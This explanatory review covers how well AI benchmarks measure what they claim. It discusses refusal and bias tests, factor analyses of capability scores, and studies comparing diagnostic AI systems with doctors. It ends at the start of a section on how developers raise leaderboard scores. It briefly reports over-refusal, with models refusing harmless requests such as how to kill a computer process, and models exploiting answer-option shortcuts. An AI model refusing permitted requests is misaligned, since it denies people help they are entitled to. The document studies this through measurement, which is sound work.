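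This is weaker evidence about format than it looks, because format almost coincides with what the benchmarks measure. Language models judged the answers on all but one of the refusal tests and on none of the other benchmarks. The judged tests might therefore differ from the others because of the judging, or because declining a harmful request has little to do with solving a problem. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test from a collection called SG-Bench, produced a ranking of models closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from other refusal tests. That suggests an effect of format, but it is only one benchmark.

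### How a bias test can follow reasoning

BBQ is a set of questions about social stereotypes. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must pick who is strong from the options Maria, John and "not answerable". The correct answer is "not answerable" because the passage has no information about who is strong. A model that associates strength with men might choose John. But a model with no such association might also choose John, or Maria, because it tends to give an answer even when the passage doesn't support one.

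BBQ's accuracy score counts all these mistakes the same. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 such questions correctly. One model's 20 mistakes all follow the stereotype, while the other's are evenly split for and against it. Both score 80%, though only the first shows a bias. BBQ has a separate bias score, but Desai and colleagues report that developers more often publish accuracy. Accuracy was the only bias result that OpenAI gave for GPT-5 and Anthropic gave for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

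To check whether BBQ accuracy is closer to reasoning or to bias, the researchers compared its average absolute correlation with reasoning tests to that with other bias tests. The correlation with reasoning tests was higher by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). They had reason to expect this because an earlier analysis by other researchers had also grouped BBQ with reasoning tests. However, the bias tests agree so little with one another that a test could easily be closer to reasoning than to bias. The result doesn't show that BBQ accuracy measures only reasoning.

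The researchers found a similar difference, 0.14, for a fairness test from the DecodingTrust collection, whose ranking of models was closer to that of knowledge tests. The test asks a model to predict from personal details whether someone earns more than $50,000, and penalises any gap between groups. A model that knows more about real inequality may predict larger gaps and get a worse score. This example is less convincing than BBQ because the researchers picked the benchmark after noticing the correlation in the same data.

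### One ability or two

A total score hides which questions a model got right. Item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams, works with the individual answers. In its simplest version, each model has an ability and each item has a difficulty on the same scale, and

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 0, because 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. The chance falls to 50% on an item of difficulty 1 and 27% on one of difficulty 2.

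Desai and colleagues used this formula to compare 37 of the benchmarks in pairs. For each pair, they hid 20% of the models' answers, estimated abilities and difficulties from the rest, and predicted the hidden answers. They did this once with a single ability per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. Suppose a model's ability is 1 on a knowledge test and −1 on a reasoning test. A single estimate would fall near 0 and predict a 50% chance of a correct answer on items of difficulty 0 in both tests. Separate estimates would correctly predict 73% on the knowledge test and 27% on the reasoning test. If the two abilities were equal, estimating them separately would not improve the predictions.

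The researchers scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. The table shows the average increase in AUC with separate abilities.

| Pair of benchmarks | Gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge tests | 0.002 |
| Two over-refusal tests | 0.010 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
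| Two reasoning tests | 0.016 |
| Two refusal tests | 0.021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Treating the two tests in a pair as measuring separate abilities improved the fit less for a reasoning test and a knowledge test than for two reasoning tests. The rankings also showed no sign that reasoning tests and knowledge tests measure different things.

Over-refusal tests worked as intended. They consist of harmless requests that may sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, and a model loses marks for refusing. Developers designed them because a model can get full marks on a refusal test by refusing everything. Models that did better on refusal tests tended to do worse on over-refusal tests, with an average correlation of −0.42. Scores on one over-refusal test, OR-Bench, also agreed much more with scores on other over-refusal tests than with scores on reasoning, knowledge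 or comprehension tests, by at least 0.52 on the measure used for BBQ.

The gain of 0.062 does not prove that refusal and over-refusal involve two separate traits. A single trait, caution, would raise scores on one test and lower them on the other. The formula cannot represent this because higher ability always makes a correct answer more likely in it. The researchers reversed the scores of the privacy and unsafe-behaviour tests to avoid this problem, but do not mention doing so here. Still, if caution were the only trait involved, the correlation would probably be much closer to −1, and it would be hard for a model to do well on both tests.

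The formula also assumes that each benchmark measures one thing, but Desai and colleagues doubt that all of them do. They treat a poor fit as a reason to examine a benchmark more closely, not as proof that it is invalid. Their two methods sometimes give conflicting results. CALM, a bias test, and EntityMatching, a reasoning test, had a fairly high rank correlation of 0.57, but modeling them with separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.063, even more than it did for refusal and over-refusal.

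### Model size and the general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a general factor. Language models show the same pattern, and some researchers have proposed a general factor for them too. Kearns suspected that this factor might largely be a proxy for model size.

Two research traditions bear on this. Social scientists use factor analysis, which treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden capabilities plus error. Computer scientists use scaling laws, which predict performance from a model's size. Kearns combined them. In simplified form, his model is

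score = L × capabilities + error

capabilities = w × log(size) + remainder

where L holds the weight of each capability in each test, and w is how much each capability grows with size. Before fitting it, he transformed the scores to allow for random guessing and for the way scores level off near 100%.

The data came from 4,395 open models tested on 19 groups of questions in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles on subjects such as dates, sarcasm and logic. The average rank correlation between groups was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 when Kearns subtracted the scores predicted from each model's size, so size accounts for only part of the agreement. In the question group that depended most on size, size explained 52% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.52). Two groups that depended on size this much, but had nothing else in common, would have a correlation of about 0.52, which is below the observed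 average of 0.64.

An ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variance that the question groups shared. In Kearns's combined model, which used transformed scores and accounted for size, the largest factor explained only 41% and the next explained 36%. Kearns also analyzed the transformed scores without accounting for size and found almost identical shares of 41% and 37%, so the transformation, rather than the adjustment for size, explains the difference.

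Kearns then tested each method's predictions by leaving out one question group at a time, fitting the method on the lower-scoring 80% of models, and predicting the results of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for his model, 1.47 for a rival method that summarises the scores without allowing for error in each test, and 3.56 for size alone. His model's improvement over the rival was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from one question group, on sequences of events. The much larger error for size alone is more informative. A model's other scores evidently contain a lot of information that helps predict results and that its parameter count doesn't, so the general factor cannot be just a measure of size.

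The sample limits these conclusions. Every question was multiple-choice, so the data cannot separate the effects of a shared ability from those of a shared format. Many models on the same leaderboard are also variants of one another, so thousands of models may amount to far fewer independent observations. According to Kearns, an earlier study cut its sample from 3,862 models to 591 partly for this reason, but he kept nearly all of his.

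### Do economic benchmarks measure something else?

Developers now promote economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work, but these may not add anything to the usual academic tests. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed scores from the firm Artificial Analysis on twelve benchmarks. Four were economic, with tasks such as producing professional documents, operating a computer from its command line and handling a bank's customers. Only 96 model configurations had scores on all twelve, and some were the same model at different levels of reasoning effort.

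Zhu tested whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. Each of the twelve benchmarks contributes one unit of variance, and the main factor accounted for 9.53 units, or 79% of the total. To check whether any further factor was real, Zhu compared it with those found in random data of the same size. Random data often gave a second factor of up to 1.57 units, but the actual second factor had only 0.91. The test therefore kept one factor and found no separate factor for economic ability.

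A predictive test seemed to favour more than one dimension. Zhu withheld each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their simple average or three factors. The average explained 77% of the variation and the three factors explained 81%. Using the factors reduced the squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. Predictions clearly improved for three of the four economic benchmarks, but the interval for τ²-Bench included zero.

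The two tests measure different things, so their results conflict less than they appear to. The predictive test checks whether one average captures everything useful in the other scores. Three factors also improved predictions for the eight non-economic benchmarks, by slightly more on average (0.048) than for the economic ones, so the extra information was not specifically economic. When Zhu withheld one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors. Zhu acknowledges that withholding all four together would better test whether economic benchmarks are distinct.

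The predictive result also depends on the statistical method. In Zhu, the three factors improved predictions with linear regression methods but worsened them with two methods based on decision trees, raising the squared error by 0.23 and 0.18. The linear methods had lower errors overall, which is a fair reason to prefer them with only 96 cases, but the analysis plan had not specified a method.

When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one. Calling this factor "economic ability" would be premature, because AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge, also loaded mainly on it, and its loading (0.69) was higher than those of two of the economic benchmarks (0.54 and 0.50).

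Release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor, since newer models tend to be better at everything. Removing the effect of date reduced that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu had predicted a drop of at least 15 points, so reported the 14.9-point drop as a failed prediction. The interval around the drop, from −5.3 to 32.7 points, is too wide to show whether removing the effect of date makes a large difference or none. Zhu had based the 15-point threshold on a misreading of Kearns, at first attributing the fall from 72% to 41% in that study to model size.

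A factor's exact share seems to depend heavily on such choices. Transforming the scores cut the largest factor's share in Kearns's data, while a similar transformation raised it to 91.8% in Zhu's. The number of factors also varies, from one under Zhu's rule to three and eight in other studies that Zhu reviews, which used different benchmarks and rules. Capability tests correlate positively in all these datasets, so this pattern is better established than any particular number of underlying abilities.

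### What agreement and disagreement can mean

A low correlation between two tests of the same construct may mean that one is faulty or that the construct has several parts. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up five signs that need not correlate. Benchmark developers may also mean different things by the same word. DecodingTrust's fairness test penalises any gap between groups, while another benchmark in the bias category rewards a model for treating groups differently when the situation calls for it. A model could do well on one and badly on the other without either test being faulty.

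Noise lowers correlations as well. If two tests would correlate 0.8 without measurement error, and each has a reliability of 0.6, the expected correlation is

0.8 × √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.48

The sample of MATH, one of the reasoning benchmarks, had only 30 questions, so a score of 50% had a standard error of 9 points. Sampling noise is less likely to explain the disagreement among larger safety tests, such as HarmBench with its 510 harmful requests.

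High correlations are harder to interpret because they could come from a general ability or from a sample with a very wide range of models. Among children aged 5 to 15, for example, arithmetic and vocabulary scores would correlate strongly because both improve with age, even though they measure different skills. Desai and colleagues warn that their comparison of constructs does not remove such overall differences in ability. Zhu points out that comparing models released at about the same time controls for release date. This would make it easier to see whether models that reason better also know more.

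Shared training methods could also produce high correlations between benchmark scores. Developers usually train a general model on prose, code and mathematics together, so a company with more money and better data tends to improve at all three at once. If companies also game many benchmarks at the same time, the scores will correlate more strongly, which will look like convergent validity.

Correlations between benchmark scores depend on which models developers have chosen to build. Cognizant, for example, trained a small model only on ARC puzzles, so there is no reason to expect it to know any medicine. A sample with many such specialised models would probably show much weaker correlations between the same tests. To find out whether reasoning and knowledge tests depend on one ability, researchers could train otherwise identical models with different amounts of reasoning practice and see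 whether their knowledge scores rise along with their reasoning scores.

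## Diagnostic tests that compare machines with doctors

To test whether a machine can diagnose as well as a doctor, researchers have to give both the same cases, because correlations between benchmarks only show how machines rank against one another. Researchers have run such studies since the 1970s, and each time they have had to decide which cases to use, how much information to give the doctors and the machine, and who should mark the answers.

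### MYCIN and INTERNIST-1

MYCIN, a program from Stanford University, recommended antibiotics by applying several hundred hand-written rules. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues published a test of it on ten patients with meningitis. Five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a trainee specialist, a junior doctor and a medical student prescribed for the same patients. Eight outside specialists then rated every prescription without knowing whose it was. They judged 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the individual Stanford specialists.

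Because the raters did not know the source, their opinion of computers could not affect MYCIN's score. The design also showed how much specialists disagree. If the researchers had used one expert's prescriptions as the answer key, every difference from that expert would have counted as an error by MYCIN. Rating the specialists too made it clear that 65% was a good score. However, eight raters and ten patients make 80 ratings, so MYCIN's lead of 65% to 62.5% was only two ratings. Blinding also does not correct for the choice of cases, and ten patients with meningitis provide little evidence about other infections.

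INTERNIST-1, a program from the University of Pittsburgh, attempted diagnosis across all of internal medicine. In a trial published in 1982, Randolph Miller, Harry Pople and Jack Myers tested it on 19 clinicopathological conferences from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). In these teaching cases, an expert known as the discussant reads an account of a real patient at Massachusetts General Hospital and reasons towards a diagnosis. A colleague then reveals the answer, often from a tissue sample. INTERNIST-1 found 25 of the 43 diagnoses in the 19 cases. The hospital's own doctors had found 28, and the discussants found 35.

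These cases have a firmer answer key than the MYCIN study had, which helps explain why researchers still use them. But they leave out much of a doctor's work. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, point out that the conferences present idealised reasoning. By the time a case reaches print, someone has questioned the patient, ordered the useful tests and cut most of the irrelevant detail. The cases also lean towards rare diseases and unusual forms of common ones. A program that suspected a rare disease in everybody might do well on them, and its score would not show how often it alarmed people with little wrong.

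### Exam questions and their shortcuts

Early work on language models relied mostly on exams. MedQA, the best-known set, consists of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam, most of which describe a patient in a short passage. A computer can mark thousands of answers in seconds. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) examined the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years. About 60% tested models on public benchmarks built from medical exams, and MedQA was the most common.

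Researchers began moving to case-based tests partly because the best models were already scoring near the maximum on multiple-choice ones. Multiple-choice tests also list the right answer among the options. When Alaa and colleagues varied the number of options in MedQA, every model did worse as the number grew.

Suhana Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in 68 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers" (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025). A model that had reasoned its way to the original answer should notice that that answer was missing. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, and by about 38 for Llama 3.3. The models whose accuracy fell most had probably been picking the option that best matched a familiar pattern. But the altered questions are also harder, because the test-taker has to rule out every other option instead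 of recognising one good one.

Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, made similar changes on a much larger scale, altering about 26,000 questions from Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory staff. Some of the original questions list several statements and offer combinations of them, such as "1, 3 and 4", as the options. In the altered version, the model has to name the exact set of true statements itself. In other questions, the researchers replaced the right option with "None of the answers is correct". The best of the 21 models, Qwen3.5-122B, lost 28 points on the English versions of the exams and 31 on the Polish ones.

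Stricter marking could explain much of that loss. With five statements there are 2⁵, or 32, possible sets, so a guess succeeds about 3% of the time instead of 20%. A model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, independently, will get the whole set right in only

0.9⁵ = 59%

of questions. Neither Bedi's team nor Lasik's gave the altered questions to doctors, so nobody knows how far people's scores would have fallen. The Polish study also left out flagship commercial models such as GPT-5.

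Memorisation is a less likely explanation in the Polish case, because a contamination check found limited signs of exposure and no consistent sign of greater exposure to the 2015 exams than to those of 2026. Altering questions can create a new shortcut. MediPhi, a small medical model, did better on the altered Polish questions than on the originals because it tended to choose "None of the answers is correct".

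Better evidence of shortcuts comes from questions that a model should be unable to answer. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study, used NEJM questions that pair a medical image with a short text. Clinicians picked out 175 that nobody could answer from the text alone, many of which just ask for the diagnosis. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, while guessing among the five options would give 20%. The standard error is under 4 points, so luck cannot explain the score without images.

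The benchmark is flawed because it gives credit for guesses that require no visual skill. GPT-5 was following the prompt when it guessed, since models were told to reply only with an option. GPT-4o often declined to answer without the image and scored 3.4%, although declining would be better in a clinic.

Gu and colleagues found that the wrong options were part of the explanation. When they replaced all four with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20%, the score expected from guessing. The original combination of options had apparently helped it answer, either because exam writers choose wrong answers that resemble the right one or because the question had appeared in its training data. With the image, the same change raised its score to 90.9%, since the unrelated options were easy to rule out.

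In another experiment, the team replaced the image in 40 questions with one that matched an originally wrong option, making that option the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83.3% to 51.7%. The drop is consistent with the model having learnt to pair certain questions with certain answers, though Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

### The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark

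Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft AI built a test that withholds most of the facts of a case until someone asks for them (*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, 2025). They converted 304 NEJM conference cases, published between 2017 and 2025, into interactive encounters.

Each encounter opens with two or three sentences about a patient. One describes a 29-year-old woman who has a sore throat, with swelling and bleeding around the tonsils, and has not improved on antimicrobial drugs. The doctor or machine can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case file. It reveals a finding only in response to a specific request and does not interpret results.

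Each visit for questions and examination costs $300, and each test has a price from a US health system's 2023 list. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, scores the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning that treatment would be largely the same.

Microsoft also built MAI-DxO, a system that takes the test by making one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks the panel's work for consistency. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The o3 model on its own suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering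 any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

For comparison, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 doctors from the United States and the United Kingdom with a median of 12 years' experience. The doctors used the same gatekeeper and worked on the 56 most recent cases, which the team had kept hidden while developing MAI-DxO.

| Who diagnosed | Cases | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
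| 21 doctors | 56 newest | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | all 304 | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | all 304 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | all 304 | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | all 304 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | all 304 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The headline claim was that MAI-DxO is four times as accurate as doctors. Almost all of that advantage comes from o3, which scored 78.6% without the panel. Adding the panel with no budget limit raised o3's accuracy by 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The panel clearly cut the cost, and weaker models gained more accuracy from it than o3 did.

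### Is the comparison with the doctors fair?

The doctors' and machines' scores in the table come from different sets of cases, but this doesn't explain the gap. MAI-DxO with o3 scored 83.9% on the 56 cases that the doctors attempted.

The choice of doctors matters more. Seventeen were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists, but many of the cases would normally go to a specialist. The doctors could not consult colleagues, textbooks or search engines. The researchers asked them to finish as many cases as they could, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. The best doctor got 41% of the cases right.

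Nori and colleagues reply that the cases are online, so a doctor with a search engine could have found the answers. They call the doctors' score a first-order approximation and ask whether a machine with knowledge of every specialty should be compared with a single doctor or a whole hospital team. It would be unreasonable to expect one generalist to solve all these cases, but a claim to beat doctors at diagnosis needs a comparison with the way doctors actually handle such patients. The discussants in the INTERNIST-1 trial found 35 of 43 diagnoses, or 81%. This is only a loose comparison, because they had the complete write-up and time to prepare, and their cases were different. Still, it suggests that the 20% score describes generalists working quickly and alone, and that the profession as a whole can do much better on this kind of case.

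The choice of rare and difficult cases affects the machine's score in a different way. Suppose that a patient's symptoms are 50 times more likely with a certain rare disease than with a common complaint, and that these are the only two possibilities. If half the patients in a collection of teaching cases have the rare disease, the probability that this patient has it is 50/51, or 98%. In an ordinary clinic where 1 in 1,000 such patients has it, the probability is

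50 / (50 + 999) = 4.8%

A system that had learnt to diagnose the rare disease from those symptoms would misdiagnose nearly every patient who had them in the clinic, despite being right in nearly every benchmark case. It is not known whether MAI-DxO would adjust to the clinic. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of their patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so they could not measure false alarms.

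When someone orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the gatekeeper also makes up a finding that fits the rest of the file. An early version replied that the result was not available, but this revealed which tests the original doctors had not thought worth doing. Made-up findings avoid that problem but create a smaller one. Because the gatekeeper has access to the final diagnosis, the findings it makes up tend to support that diagnosis, whereas a real biopsy can miss the diseased tissue or come back unclear.

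In a transcript from June 2025, MAI-DxO arrived at Erdheim-Chester disease as a suspected diagnosis for a 63-year-old woman who was short of breath. In this rare disorder, certain immune cells build up in the tissues. MAI-DxO ordered a biopsy and X-rays of the leg bones. The gatekeeper invented both results, and both pointed clearly to that disease.

A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as possible problems, none of which gave away the diagnosis. The doctors in the trial used the same gatekeeper, so the answers it made up could have helped them just as much. But tests that never mislead give the biggest advantage to someone who orders many decisive ones.

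Contamination looks like a minor concern here. Most of the 56 newest cases appeared after the models' training data ended, and the machines did at least as well on them as on the older ones. The marking also seems sound. Physicians independently graded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the o3 judge on five, four of which they thought it had marked too strictly. So o3 is unlikely to have favoured answers from a system built on itself.

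### Who writes the cases, and who marks them

In *Nature* (2025), Tao Tu and colleagues compared AMIE, a Google system that holds diagnostic conversations, with 20 primary care doctors in 159 scenarios. Actors played the patients and typed their replies without knowing whether they were talking to a doctor or to AMIE. Specialists judged AMIE's diagnoses more accurate than the doctors' and rated its consultations higher on 30 of 32 measures. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations. A model writes the next reply, and another model checks that reply against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation.

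Buckley and colleagues built CPC-Bench from 7,102 NEJM conferences going back to 1923. Its ten tasks include choosing the next test, finding the source of a medical claim and reading images. The table compares the three with Microsoft's benchmark.

| Test | Who wrote the cases | Who marks the answers | How the developers checked the marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE consultations | Clinical examiners in Canada, the UK and India | Specialists and the patient-actors | Three specialists rated each consultation, and the median counted |
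| HealthBench | Physicians and language models | GPT-4.1, using criteria from 262 physicians | Comparison with physicians' own verdicts on a sample |
| CPC-Bench | Hospital doctors, with some questions by language models | GPT-4.1 for diagnoses and test plans | 86% agreement with physicians on 1,467 lists of diagnoses |
| Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark | Hospital doctors, with invented findings by a language model | o3 | Agreement with physicians on 107 of 112 diagnoses |

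The AMIE trial comes closest to a real consultation, because the machine has to get the history from someone playing a frightened or confused patient. The conversations are typed, however, which suits a language model but is unfamiliar to most doctors as a way of talking to patients. HealthBench covers far more than diagnosis, including when to send someone to hospital and how to admit uncertainty. Its criteria give a reply credit for each relevant point, which tends to favour long, thorough answers over the brief ones a busy doctor might write.

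Using a language model as the marker makes a large benchmark affordable, but its errors can distort the scores. Suppose that a marker is wrong 14% of the time, on right and wrong answers alike. A model that deserves 80% would then receive

0.80 × 0.86 + 0.20 × 0.14 = 72%

When the same grader scores two models, it distorts both scores in roughly the same way, so their ranking should usually hold. Comparing a machine with doctors is less reliable when a model grades the machine and people grade the doctors.

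Buckley and colleagues also built a system, Dr. CaBot, that writes a discussion of each case in the style of an NEJM discussant. It retrieves two similar cases as examples, searches medical abstracts and cites what it finds. On the text tasks in CPC-Bench it scored 81%, compared with 76% for o3, the model it is built on. On image tasks the two scored about the same, at 68% and 67%.

Five physicians read pairs of discussions, one by CaBot and one by the original expert, and correctly identified which was which in 26% of trials. Guessing would have given 50%, so they could tell the two apart to some extent but attached the wrong labels, much as judges in the Turing test experiments picked a prompted GPT-4.5 over real people. Physicians also rated CaBot's discussions higher for overall quality, justification, citations and engagement. The quality ratings matter more here than the misidentifications,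 because CaBot's developers had told it to copy the experts' style.

In the latest version of the study, CaBot used a newer model, GPT-5.4, on referral letters for 72 patients who had applied to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research programme for people whose doctors could not diagnose their illness. CaBot named the specific disease or gene in 64% of cases. For 46 of the patients, however, the network had only a leading theory to compare CaBot's answer with, and some of the letters mentioned the eventual diagnosis. Among 26 cases whose letters did not, CaBot named the disease or gene in 8 (31%). This figure is more informative, and it is still impressive given that other doctors had failed to diagnose these patients.

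### Emergency-room records

Most of these tests use cases tidied up for teaching. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues also used ordinary hospital records in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, published in *Science* in April 2026. They gave OpenAI's o1 and two experienced internal medicine doctors the records of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. For each patient, the model and the doctors listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient, after the emergency doctor's examination, and on admission to a ward or intensive care.

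The table shows how often each list contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages. At admission, o1 led the better doctor by two patients out of 76. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, concluded that "it works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department", according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

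An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024), describes how the sample was chosen. The researchers drew it at random from patients the hospital had admitted, which left out people the emergency doctors had sent home. As with the NEJM cases, the study therefore cannot show how often the model would suspect serious illness in someone who did not have it.

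The records also contained other clinicians' judgements. The nurse's notes included a presumptive diagnosis, the emergency doctor's notes explained their decisions, and the admission notes set out an assessment and a plan. By the last stage, o1 and the two doctors were partly reporting what the treating doctors already believed. They all read the same notes, so this did not favour o1, but it may be why the scores drew closer together. The first stage is the best test of independent judgement, and o1 had its largest lead there.

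Two other physicians decided the true diagnosis from each patient's full record, including follow-up visits, and later marked the lists. They gave the same mark in 54% of cases (κ = 0.51), which is moderate agreement. To hide the source of each answer, the researchers converted them all into plain ranked lists and spelled out the abbreviations.

Brodeur and colleagues report that the blinding worked, because one marker correctly identified the source of only 15.2% of the lists and the other 3.1%. But the first marker answered "can't tell" for 83.6%. If both percentages refer to all the lists, as seems likely, that marker guessed on the remaining 16.4% and was right in 93% of those guesses. Some of the lists must have had a recognisable style, but the effect on the results is probably small, since the same marker couldn't tell the source of most lists.

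The study also included five experiments with written cases, most of which compared an earlier version of o1 with doctors' results from previous studies. On five cases about managing treatment, the model's median score was 89%, compared with 34% for doctors using their usual resources. On 20 virtual patients, it got full marks for explaining its reasoning in 78 of 80 responses, while experienced doctors did so in 28 of 80. Those marks measure how well someone documents their reasoning, and a doctor may think a case through without writing it all down.

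On two other measures, the model was not significantly better than doctors. One was listing the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. The other was a set of six diagnostic cases, on which the model scored 97% and doctors using their usual resources scored 74%. With so few cases, this difference fell just short of significance. The cases had never been published, so the model cannot have seen them in training and memorisation does not explain its high score.

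The word "superhuman" disappeared from the title between the preprint and the version in *Science*. Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency-room experiment a proof of concept, because decisions there are often more about which patients to treat first and where to send them than about naming the disease. They point out that doctors can see and hear a patient, while this study used only text. The o1 model is now old, and they expect newer ones to do as well or better. They ask for trials with patients, because the model's output didn't affect anyone's treatment in this study.

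### Checking a medical benchmark against hospital records

Researchers can also use hospital records to test the benchmarks themselves. Alaa and colleagues argue that medical benchmarks need construct validation, as psychological tests do, and that medicine is well suited to it because hospitals already record what happened to real patients. If MedQA measures medical knowledge that a model can use, models that score well on it should also do well on patient cases that required the same knowledge.

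In a study at a large academic hospital, researchers took each MedQA question whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis and found ten doctors' notes in which that drug or diagnosis appeared in the plan for the patient. They then tested seven models on both the questions and the patient cases from the notes. Their main measure, α, is the share of patient cases a model got right among those matched to questions it had answered correctly.

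Their data also allow a calculation of β, the share it got right among cases matched to questions it had answered wrongly. If m is the model's accuracy on MedQA and a is its accuracy on all the patient cases, then

a = mα + (1 − m)β

β = (a − mα) / (1 − m)

This assumes that every question has the same number of matched cases.

| Model | MedQA (m) | Patient cases (a) | After a right answer (α) | After a wrong answer (β) |
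|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

The models' ranking on the MedQA exam questions had almost no correlation with their ranking on the patient cases (about −0.04). GPT-4 fell from second on the exam questions to second to last on the patient cases, while Llama 3 rose from sixth to first. With only seven models, though, this result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.75 and 0.75. GPT-4 also failed to respond to many of the hospital notes, which lowered its score for a reason that may be unrelated to medical knowledge.

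Alaa and colleagues conclude that a right answer on MedQA poorly predicts success with similar patients, because α is only slightly higher than a. MedQA looks better when α is compared with β. PMY MedLlama was about five times as likely to get a patient case right when it had answered the matching question correctly as when it had answered wrongly, and for three other models the ratio was between 2.5 and 4. For most of these models, MedQA therefore seems to give some information about which diseases and drugs a model knows. It is much less useful for choosing a model, and even after a right answer the models failed on about half of the matching patients or more.

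Some of those failures may come from the matching, because two patients can share a diagnosis and have little else in common. Alaa and colleagues suggest that clinicians should help to define which cases are similar enough. MedQA also differs from the hospital notes in content, with a larger share about diagnosis and a smaller share about treatment. Its short passages mention far fewer medical concepts than a real note, where much of the detail is irrelevant to the decision.

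Alaa and colleagues describe their experiments as a demonstration that such checks are possible. They propose that hospitals run public benchmarks against their own records and publish only the results, so that no patient data would leave the hospital. Researchers could then rank the benchmarks by how well they predict performance in hospitals, and developers could choose the ones that predict it well in hospitals like those they want to sell to. One objection is that researchers with access to hospital records could test the models on those instead. Alaa and colleagues reply that most researchers have no such access, and that building a test from real records still involves choosing which patients and which decisions to include.

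## How developers raise benchmark scores

Checking a benchmark against hospital records is useful only if the model that researchers test is the one a hospital would get. That depends on the developer, who decides which version of a model to submit, what to train it on and which results to publish. Evidence about these decisions comes from leaderboards' submission records, the notes companies publish with new models, and comparisons of the version a company tested with the version it released. This evidence shows what developers did and what they could have done, but seldom why. A company that tests 27 versions of a model may be gaming a leaderboard, or may just want to know which one people like best.

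### How LMArena turns votes into ratings

Much of the evidence concerns Chatbot Arena, a website run by the organisation LMArena and now known as Arena. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Simply counting wins would be unfair to models that met strong opponents. LMArena instead fits a Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each model i a strength πᵢ such that

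P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The fit finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. LMArena then converts these strengths to a scale like the chess rating scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time, and a 10-point lead means winning 51.4% of the time.

The formula can rank two models against each other even if they have never been compared directly. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it implies that A would usually beat C. This assumes that the votes are a fair sample and that the kinds of request stay much the same. But visitors' requests change, and LMArena often retires older models, which then aren't tested on the newer requests. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the final ranking.

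### Private testing

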